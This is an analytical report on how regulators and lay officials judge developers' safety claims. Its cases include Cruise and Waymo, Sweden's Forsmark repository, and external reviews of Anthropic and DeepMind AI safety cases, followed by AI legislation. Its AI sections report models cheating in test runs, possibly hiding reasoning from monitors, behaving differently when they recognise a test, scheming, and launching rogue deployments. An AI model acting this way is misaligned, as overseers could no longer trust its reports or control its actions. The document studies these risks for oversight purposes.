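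The main opponent was the city. After the vote, San Francisco agencies, including the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, applied for a rehearing. They said that by 7 August driverless cars had obstructed firefighters and other emergency workers more than 50 times, including by driving over fire hoses and entering emergency scenes. They also complained that the CPUC had checked the companies against its minimum requirements without asking whether those requirements were good enough. Senior police and fire officials had testified in the week of the vote that the cars were "not ready for prime time", according to Mission Local (2023). Supporters included many people with impaired vision, who told the commission that the cars gave them more freedom and security, according to ABC7 News' *Cruise, Waymo get green light to give paid rides 24/7*.

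Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma wanted to wait until November so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars away from emergencies. She lost both votes, 3–1. John Reynolds, who voted with the majority, had been a lawyer for Cruise until 2021 and did not recuse himself. He acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed in the cars' potential to make roads safer. In a strict safety-case regime, missing data would count against the applicant.

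A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of another Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Over the next few days, Cruise staff showed officials a video of the crash but didn't tell them about the dragging. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had meant to let the video "speak for itself". In several meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. The DMV, which said it had seen footage only up to the car's first stop, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and General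 Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo's record has been much better. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The company has an interest in this result, and the human estimates involve some judgement, but the study was peer reviewed and the difference is large. The distance is still too short to compare death rates usefully, because human drivers would kill fewer than one person on average over that many miles.

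The city complained mainly about blocked streets and interference with emergency services, which the good crash record doesn't address. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. That same month, Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Cars that rarely injure anyone can still obstruct fire engines, so the commissioners' critics and Waymo's supporters can both point to evidence that they were right.

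The two votes are unusually close to a controlled comparison because the same people judged both companies on the same day under the same rules. They reached the same result for Cruise, whose permits the DMV suspended ten weeks later, and for Waymo, which went on to build a strong safety record. This doesn't prove that Cruise's application was worse than Waymo's on the evidence available in August. But checking whether the applications were complete could hardly have distinguished them, and Shiroma's request might have produced some of the information that could have distinguished them.

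### Copper canisters at Forsmark

Sweden plans to put its spent nuclear fuel in copper canisters, surround each one with clay, and bury them about 500 metres underground at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. SKB, a waste company owned by the nuclear industry, applied for permission in 2011 and submitted a safety analysis covering a million years. The radiation regulator, SSM, and an environmental court both had to advise the government, which would make the decision (Swahn, 2018, *Decision time for Sweden's final repository for spent nuclear fuel*).

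Johan Swahn directed MKG, an environmental organisation that opposed the application. MKG and several academic researchers argued that the copper might corrode much faster than SKB expected. Some researchers had reported experiments in which copper appeared to corrode even in water without oxygen, but SKB and other scientists disputed the results. The critics had six years to study the application before they put their objections to the court at hearings in autumn 2017, in which SSM's specialists also took part.

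The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority and the Land and Environment Court published their advice on the same day, 23 January 2018. The Authority's *Pronouncement on licence applications for permission to develop facilities* (2018) recommended approval. The court found that the investigation met the high standards of Swedish environmental law "except in one respect, the safety of the canister". It wanted more evidence on five questions about the canister's copper, including pitting, cracking under stress and the effects of radiation.

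Readers of the ruling described it very differently. According to MKG, the court "said no". SKB's *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process* reported that the court "approves large parts of the application", although SKB's managing director conceded that the company hadn't fully answered the questions about the canister. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel* described the ruling as a finding that the repository was permissible if SKB supplied more documentation. All three descriptions are defensible, but a minister who read only one would have started with a different idea of the problem depending on which one it was.

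SSM knew about the corrosion questions, but it thought that they weren't serious and that SKB could probably resolve them at a later stage of licensing, when SSM would review the design again. The court wanted the answers before it could call the repository permissible. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when a developer has to prove its claim, and someone can have a sound view on that without being a corrosion scientist. The court also had some technical expertise, since Swedish environmental courts include technically trained judges.

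The government gave SKB a chance to respond, and the company submitted around twenty reports and scientific publications with new experiments and calculations on the canister. SSM still supported the application. The government approved the repository in January 2022, the court issued the detailed environmental permit in October 2024, and construction started a few months later. MKG continued to dispute the evidence on copper.

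No outcome within anyone's lifetime will show whether the approval was right, but the court's reasoning is easier to assess. It accepted the site, the rock, the clay and the environmental assessment, and objected to the part of the argument about the canister. A court that was merely strict would probably have objected to more. The court may have singled out the canister because the best-organised critics did, but those critics had technical reasons that it could examine, and SSM was there to answer them. Whether the extra evidence was worth the time and money depends on how likely the original analysis was to be wrong.

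### Leveson's charge

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that safety cases encourage the failures that Haddon-Cave found. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defined a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe, and set out her objections. Her best-known objection is that arguing that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because people can nearly always find evidence for it.

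She has also suggested that the bias passes to the regulator. In a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her as arguing that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. This is the more important claim for lay decision-makers, who know less and so are less able to resist the developer's view of the problem.

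Her alternative is for regulators to require a particular process. Leveson (2014) argued in the same discussion that confirmation bias doesn't arise when a company has to follow one, because the company doesn't choose what to tell the regulator or leave out negative evidence. Peter Ladkin (2014), another specialist in system safety, asked why engineers who approve designs for civil aviation authorities don't then suffer from the bias "in spades". A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same evidence for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and he saw no sign of a systematic bias.

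The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified before the first crash in 2018, is a problem for both sides of this exchange. American airliner certification relies heavily on required tests and analyses, yet Boeing's engineers still made a convenient assumption about pilots and kept it after a test had cast doubt on it. A required process therefore doesn't remove the developer's influence over what the regulator learns. The case also gives reason to doubt that authorised engineers are immune to bias, since some of them knew about the test and didn't report it.

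Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is a real danger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of Leveson's other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. But they consider confirmation bias a credible concern, while noting that people could ask the same questions about any safety activity. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says that researchers have shown that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

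In reply, *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* points out that the company chooses the arguments in its safety case but the regulator scrutinises them. This is a good answer if the regulator has time and expertise and is willing to reject the case. The MOD's Nimrod team had the authority to scrutinise BAE Systems' work but hardly used it, and a legislator may not know how to scrutinise a safety case.

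Another response is to make the writers of a safety case argue against it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, agree that human judgement is prone to confirmation bias and say that vigorous, sceptical debate is the best defence. In their method, reviewers search systematically for defeaters (reasons to doubt the case) and record why each one fails or what change removed it. They can also build a complete countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe.

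Such a record would help a lay reader by giving her questions she wouldn't have thought to ask, but it could mislead her if it left out an important doubt. Suppose a developer lists 50 doubts about its model and answers them all convincingly, but omits the possibility that it ran other, unreported batches of tests. The list would make the safety case more persuasive without fixing its main flaw. Engineers whose employer wants to launch have some reason to prefer doubts they can answer, so an outsider should be able to add to the list.

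Even specialists can find the worse document more convincing. A slide in Bloomfield (2025), *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, includes the question "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?" Safety work can also increase people's confidence more than their knowledge of real problems, which *Probative Blindness* treats as a general hazard of safety activities. Similarly, people who questioned a lone AI consultant in the debate experiments became more confident but no more accurate.

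Neither side has much data. Researchers could give several teams of engineers the same system with planted hazards, ask half the teams to write a safety case and half to follow a required process, and count the hazards each team reported. They could then give the results to officials and see which format led to better decisions. Leveson's critique is plausible, but without a study like this there is little basis for saying how large the bias is or whether her alternative is less biased.

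### Inquiries mostly follow disasters

People outside the project learned that QinetiQ hadn't read the Nimrod safety case only after a fatal fire. If the aircraft, XV230, had been retired before the fuel leaked, QinetiQ's sign-off would probably have seemed normal. Inquiries are slow and expensive, and governments rarely pay for one when nothing has gone wrong. Regulators who read a safety case properly and were right to approve it mostly leave no comparable record.

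This makes it easy to mistake common habits for causes. Suppose officials approve 1,000 systems, ten end in disaster, and inquiries find that nobody had properly read the safety cases for eight of those ten. If officials failed to properly read 800 of the 1,000 safety cases, the disaster rate was 1% whether or not they had read them, so reading made no difference. If the number was only 200, the rates were 4% for systems with unread safety cases and 0.25% for the rest, a 16-fold difference. The inquiries' findings would be the same in both situations.

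Investigators also know what went wrong. Haddon-Cave's team could go straight to Hazard H73, while a reviewer in 2004 would have seen one entry in a long list. Some of his criticisms don't depend on hindsight, because leaving 40% of the hazards open was a bad sign whichever of them caused the fire. The classification of H73 as "Tolerable" is harder to judge fairly from a summary written after 14 people had died, although he concluded that it was plainly wrong at the time.

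The Waymo vote and the Forsmark proceedings correct for this only slightly. Neither followed a disaster, but both left detailed records because an organised opponent contested them, and uncontested approvals may work differently. As with rejected drugs, a regulator that wrongly refuses a safe system leaves nothing to investigate.

Regulators could get better evidence by choosing a few approvals and refusals at random each year and giving outside engineers the documents, interviews and time that an accident inquiry would have. The engineers should judge the argument before they learn what the regulator decided. Even a small sample would give some idea of how often officials approve a safety case that nobody has read.

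## Published expert reviews of AI developers' safety cases

Outside experts have recently begun to publish reviews of AI developers' safety arguments. Unlike accident inquiries, these reviews don't start from a known failure. They show the faults a specialist finds in a document that a lay reader might accept. Some of these faults are easy to understand without scientific training, but finding them required access to unpublished records or patiently comparing published ones.

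### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has published three reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Two concerned sabotage risk, the chance that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The third concerned the chance that a model could cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

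In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR mostly accepted Anthropic's case. It agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, but thought Anthropic had overstated what its behavioural tests could show, because a model might have learned to recognise a test and behave well without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training hadn't penalised the model for writing down suspicious thoughts. A model penalised in this way might respond by hiding such thoughts from anyone who monitors its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure of this kind was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first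 answer was dishonest, but a reader who saw only the draft couldn't have known that the answer was doubtful.

METR had stronger doubts about Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), it agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain whether Anthropic's tests would catch a model that hid its goals, because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 test runs, compared with five for the previous version, although it had tested the two slightly differently. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

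### None of sixteen

METR's May 2026 review gives an example of a weak argument for a conclusion that is probably true. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low for now because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in AI or other key fields and was not very close to doing so. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

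This sounds unanimous, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with it:

- Five of the 16 had first answered differently. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.
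- Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk. This could correct mistakes in one direction only, even if nobody felt any pressure to change an answer.
- One of the five never gave a direct answer to the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a negative one.
- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 45% would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was zero.
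- The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers, because one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also pointed out that Anthropic had ruled out only full automation of AI research, and that progress might still speed up dangerously if AI systems ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

Still, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of anyone automating a field of research with it. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the company's report.

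The lack of reports is fairly good evidence, because many people would have tried to automate their research and some would have announced it if they had succeeded. But this evidence exists only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to release it. An official who approved the release in February because of the survey would have made the right decision, but the survey was a poor reason for it.

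The table shows what it took to find some of the faults in the three reviews.

| Fault | What a reader needed to find it |
|---|---|
| Five employees first gave a different answer | A second document that Anthropic had published about the model |
| One of them never answered directly | Private correspondence with Anthropic |
| The lowest survey answer covered anything below 50% | The questionnaire, which Anthropic showed METR privately |
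| Training may have taught a model to hide its reasoning | A precise question, followed by Anthropic's own investigation |
| Partial automation could also be dangerous | Some knowledge of how AI research works |
| A model may behave better when it recognises a test | Technical knowledge of AI models |

A legislator could understand the problems with the survey once someone explained them. METR's specialists also missed one of these problems at first. In March they wrote that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones. They corrected this in the later review, after Anthropic told them about the missing answer.

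### Four person-months on one safety case

Six people reviewed a safety case by Google DeepMind, working mostly from published documents, whereas METR could ask Anthropic questions. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests suggested Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

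In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe their review, on which each of them spent about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. They first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns, to avoid influencing one another. They then examined its scope, worked out for themselves how the system might cause harm, searched each step for defeaters and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three countercases. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield helped to develop. As Leveson recommends, they tried to show that the system was unsafe.

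Some of the reviewers' main objections were about what DeepMind was claiming. The company hadn't defined "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind also hadn't described the system, so the safety case might have covered the model alone, or the model with tools, long-term memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" might have meant use by a research team or by all of Google's approximately 185,000 employees. A lay official could ask about all of these points, and she would need the answers to know what she was approving.

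The reviewers also found an analogy where DeepMind had promised evidence. One premise was that people under a company's normal oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples", a label that might well have satisfied a lay reader. The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph arguing that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. They objected that DeepMind hadn't said what the oversight consisted of, and that AI systems differ from employees in ways that matter, such as speed.

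Barrett and colleagues offered two accidents as counterexamples to DeepMind's premise. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in under an hour. The CrowdStrike failure contradicts the premise as DeepMind worded it, but the Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold. Because both were accidents, they are weak evidence about how well oversight prevents deliberate sabotage.

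The reviewers asked whether DeepMind would be more likely to see these test results if its claim were true than if it were false. They concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. As an invented example, suppose a model without an ability fails a set of tests 95% of the time, and a model with the ability fails them 60% of the time because the tests don't bring it out. A reader who thought the two possibilities equally likely should then be only about 61% sure, after a failure, that the ability is absent. The reviewers published no such figures because they considered the inputs too subjective.

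Other developers have the same difficulty. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure test results are informative outside the test setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

The review may be somewhat harsh. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as exploratory research, and they applied the stricter standard. They also praised the safety case as unusually explicit and said that its gaps reflected the state of the field. DeepMind could comment on a draft but had no second round in which to answer the objections in full. The review shows that DeepMind's published argument fell well short of establishing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, but it doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

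### Who chooses the reviewer, and who can stop the review

An expert review is more useful to a lay official if the developer can't control the result. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it access to their models and credits for using them. Anthropic can still influence METR through access to its models, because a reviewer that needs a company's cooperation has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

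Anthropic had the right to veto publication of either 2026 review but didn't use it. It made no redactions to the May review, and METR reworded one minor point in the March review to protect confidential information. A veto can still distort what the public learns, even without edits, because readers see only the reviews that the company allows. But METR had permission to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. Readers could therefore have noticed if a review had been blocked, and sceptical readers could have assumed the worst, as in the economists' model of disclosure.

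METR also had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust. In 2025, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to its checklist, to compare their accounts, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training. A reviewer with this level of access can find gaps and contradictions but might well miss deliberate deception by the company.

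None of the four reviews came before the model's public release, so none could have prevented it. Four person-months is a lot of work when companies want to release models quickly. But METR completed its March 2026 review in about three weeks, including a second version for a revised report, so a review before release looks feasible if the developer shares its draft early enough.

A developer can also go without a review. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested a review of the August 2026 risk report but had not. The FDA similarly decides which drugs to send to its advisory committees.

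### An assessment of four companies

A reviewer can write its own risk assessment instead of starting from the developer's argument. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored them. METR then assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in early 2026 but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. It expected the danger to grow within months.

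The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. However, any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information. If a fifth company had taken part and left, readers wouldn't have known, so they couldn't have concluded anything from its absence. In this respect, the reviews of Anthropic's reports gave sceptical readers more information, despite the veto.

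METR acknowledges other compromises. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which may have been ordinary good editing. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, although a legislator deciding whether one developer needs closer supervision than another would want that comparison.

### Evaluators inside the company

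In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let "embedded" evaluators work inside their offices. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic will pay directly and already ran a joint business group with. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

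Publication rights were also in dispute. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it only redacted confidential information and wasn't seeking approval over full reports.

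On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were now based at the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they can't see customer data, legal advice or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say so publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much. As written, these terms are much better than those METR had in the spring, and someone with this access could read the survey answers instead of relying on a summary.

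Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners report to an authority with legal powers, whereas METR can publish a warning but can't order anyone to act on it.

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, colleagues who believe the two employees' account may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

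### Whether these documents are safety cases at all

Some safety engineers think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that engineers in older industries start a safety case early in the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. Much of the AI literature instead describes a document that a developer writes after building the model, using test results to argue that the model is safe to release. In aviation, an engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety.

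They also argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries, but that this record is no reason to trust an AI developer's safety case if the developer leaves out the methods those industries use. Lay officials may be especially likely to overlook this. Someone who has heard that nuclear plants and oil platforms need safety cases may give an AI company's document the same credit because it has the same name.

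Feakins and colleagues use the distinction to answer critics of safety cases within AI research. Greenblatt, one of these critics, argues that safety cases harm developers' thinking and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence throughout development, and that his criticism fits "paper safety", in which a document serves only to rubber-stamp a decision. They also doubt the value of a rival "risk case" alongside the safety case, an idea some AI researchers have taken up, because the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

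The DeepMind review supports part of this argument. One of its countercases is that DeepMind relied on tests of the finished product and offered no assurance about the process or organisation behind it. But established methods don't guarantee a good safety case. Experienced aerospace companies produced the Nimrod's under military rules, and it still became a paper exercise. AI developers could also reply that nobody designs a model's abilities part by part, as engineers design an engine, so tests of the finished model have to count for more.

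### How practitioners become confident

In the older industries, the usual way to gain confidence in a safety case is to have someone else review it. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people from their own professional networks who had worked on real safety cases. All 19 had used some form of review, though one thought people trusted it too much. Nine had used checklists.

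Twelve participants had used defeaters. One recalled that the first time their organisation searched for these doubts systematically, it found about 25 problems it had missed in earlier safety cases, around a dozen of them hard to fix. But some participants worried that people unfamiliar with the method would criticise a safety case unduly if it still listed doubts that had already been answered. A lay official may therefore receive a version that leaves out doubts the engineers had recorded.

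Officials might prefer a single figure for how confident the experts are. Researchers have proposed several methods for calculating one, but 13 of the 19 practitioners viewed these methods negatively, and only two had used one of them on a real system. Some feared that outsiders would trust a number with no sound basis, because numbers are reliable elsewhere in engineering. These interviews show how practitioners become confident but not whether their confidence is justified.

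### Language models as reviewers

Few legislatures could pay for four person-months of expert time on every safety case, so a cheap automated review would be attractive. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review four safety and similar cases, including one for a medical infusion pump. A human assessor rated the resulting 960 reviews.

With detailed instructions, the models were often useful. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the infusion-pump case included no evidence for its claim that the danger of overinfusion had been dealt with. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same criticism, then wrongly applied it to another claim that did have evidence, apparently because the two claims had the same label. All four models sometimes invented details, and their ratings of the cases' quality agreed about as much as they would have by chance. Yu and colleagues concluded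 that human reviewers were still necessary.

Much more capable models have appeared since then, so these error rates probably overstate the problem today. But better models can still be missing information they need. In the experiment, the reviewing models criticised some cases for citing outside documents because the models didn't have those documents. Even a more capable model couldn't have discovered from Anthropic's published report alone that one employee never answered the question.

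A reviewing model from the same developer might share blind spots with the model under review, or be biased towards it. In March 2026, METR advised Anthropic to use several different models for its important automated checks and to have people verify the models' judgements. An official could similarly use models from competing companies.

### What reaches the official

METR's reviews are long and technical, so a busy official will probably read a summary or a headline instead. PulseAugur published a computer-written item about the March review, titled *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*. The headline is reasonably fair, but it omits the words "not negligible" and the fact that METR's confidence depended partly on the model's weeks of public use.

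The reviewers' labels can also mislead. METR calls a fault "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the developer's main conclusion. In the May 2026 review, METR found the argument inadequate but listed no critical issues, because other evidence supported the conclusion. An official who looked only for critical issues would conclude that the argument had passed. METR explained that without the other evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have called some of the faults critical.

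Revising a report during review can also hide its original faults from readers. During the 2025 review, Anthropic responded to many of METR's criticisms, and the number of significant issues fell from six to three and of minor ones from 17 to nine. This improved the final report, but someone who read only the final review would have thought the first draft was better than it was. For the 2026 reports, METR published reviews of both the original and revised versions, and METR (2026) recommends the reviews of the originals.

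In May, readers learned different things about the missing survey answer depending on which version of METR's review they read. The executive summary of the original version lists it as a significant issue. METR wrote the updated version on the assumption that Anthropic would correct its report, so the executive summary there does not criticize how the company presented its evidence, and the missing answer appears only in a footnote and an appendix.

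A fair summary for a minister could be short: "METR thinks the risk is very low. It does not think Anthropic's report shows this, and it relied on its own tests and on months of public use." If her staff passed on only the first sentence, the minister would have accurate information but would probably assume that Anthropic's argument was sound.

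## How lawmakers and regulators have treated AI developers' safety claims since 2024

Most AI laws passed recently require developers to publish safety documents or report incidents, but let them release a model without government approval of a safety case. Lawmakers have therefore judged developers' claims mostly indirectly, by deciding which rules to pass and which incidents to investigate.

### Publication, audit or approval

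California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework describing its approach to safety, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It must also report critical incidents to the state, and it can be fined for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could meet these duties with a poor safety argument, as long as it described its approach honestly and followed its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, works similarly and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

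The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a safety case. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Those that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold, much as a safety case does. Signatories usually have to bring in independent evaluators, whom they choose. The AI Office doesn't approve models before release, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to withdraw it.

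The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement that President Donald Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The accord commits the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings.

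| Law or agreement | What the developer produces | Outside audit | Official approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, reports on new models and incident reports | Not required | No |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing new | Optional, with rules for the auditors | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework and incident reports | Not required | No |
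| EU AI Act with its code of practice | A framework and a report on each model for the AI Office | Usually, by evaluators the developer chooses | No, but the Commission can act afterwards |
| White House accord | Internal controls and oversight teams | Promised | No |

The federal government has restricted particular models at least once, placing export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lifting them around the end of June 2026, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Export controls limit who may receive a technology, so lifting them doesn't mean the government accepted a safety case.

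### What a Californian auditor will check

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about independent AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designation (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire a designated auditor, but those that do may pay market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

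The ban on paying for results removes the most direct incentive to endorse a weak safety case, but an auditor who wants repeat business still has a reason to please the developer. A developer can also shop around. If it approaches five auditors, and each has an independent 20% chance of endorsing an unsound safety case, the chance that at least one endorses it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. SB 813 doesn't require the developer to disclose audits it abandoned, so an official could see the one endorsement without knowing about the other attempts.

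Legislators changed the bill's definition of an audit as they revised it. An earlier version defined an audit as a check on whether a model meets minimum requirements for safety, reliability and similar qualities. The final version defines it as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its models without judging whether the tests show that the models are safe. Haddon-Cave recalled a similar complaint about auditors who chased paper trails.

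The legislators also reduced a certificate's weight in court. Under one early version, a developer whose certified model hurt someone could have used the certificate as a defence against liability. A later version would have required courts to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Judges and juries can therefore dismiss an audit as worthless, but they will have to assess it themselves.

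Designated auditors must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and changes in funding. The law doesn't require these reports to include findings about particular models. The reports may help legislators decide which auditors to trust, as Goldman's novice has to do, but they won't show whether a particular safety case is sound.

AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, according to CalMatters. The bill's register of auditors must open by January 2029, and after that only registered auditors may do this work.

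The laws met little resistance in the legislature. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Its sponsor, Jerry McNerney, said that AI needed more oversight as the public learned about its potential risks to humanity, CIO Dive reports. Business groups had been more doubtful. In 2025, a California Assembly analysis of AB 1405 mentioned a software trade group's concern that AI auditing was costly and still developing. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because auditors had no objective standards, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. The Chamber's members would have to pay for audits, but its criticism is still reasonable, because a register that identifies auditors can't make them competent if nobody agrees on what a good audit is.

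### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

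OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes and, after Wiener amended the bill, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Experts were divided too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill, while the equally prominent Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng opposed it. Comparing the scientists' credentials would have done little to help the governor decide who was right.

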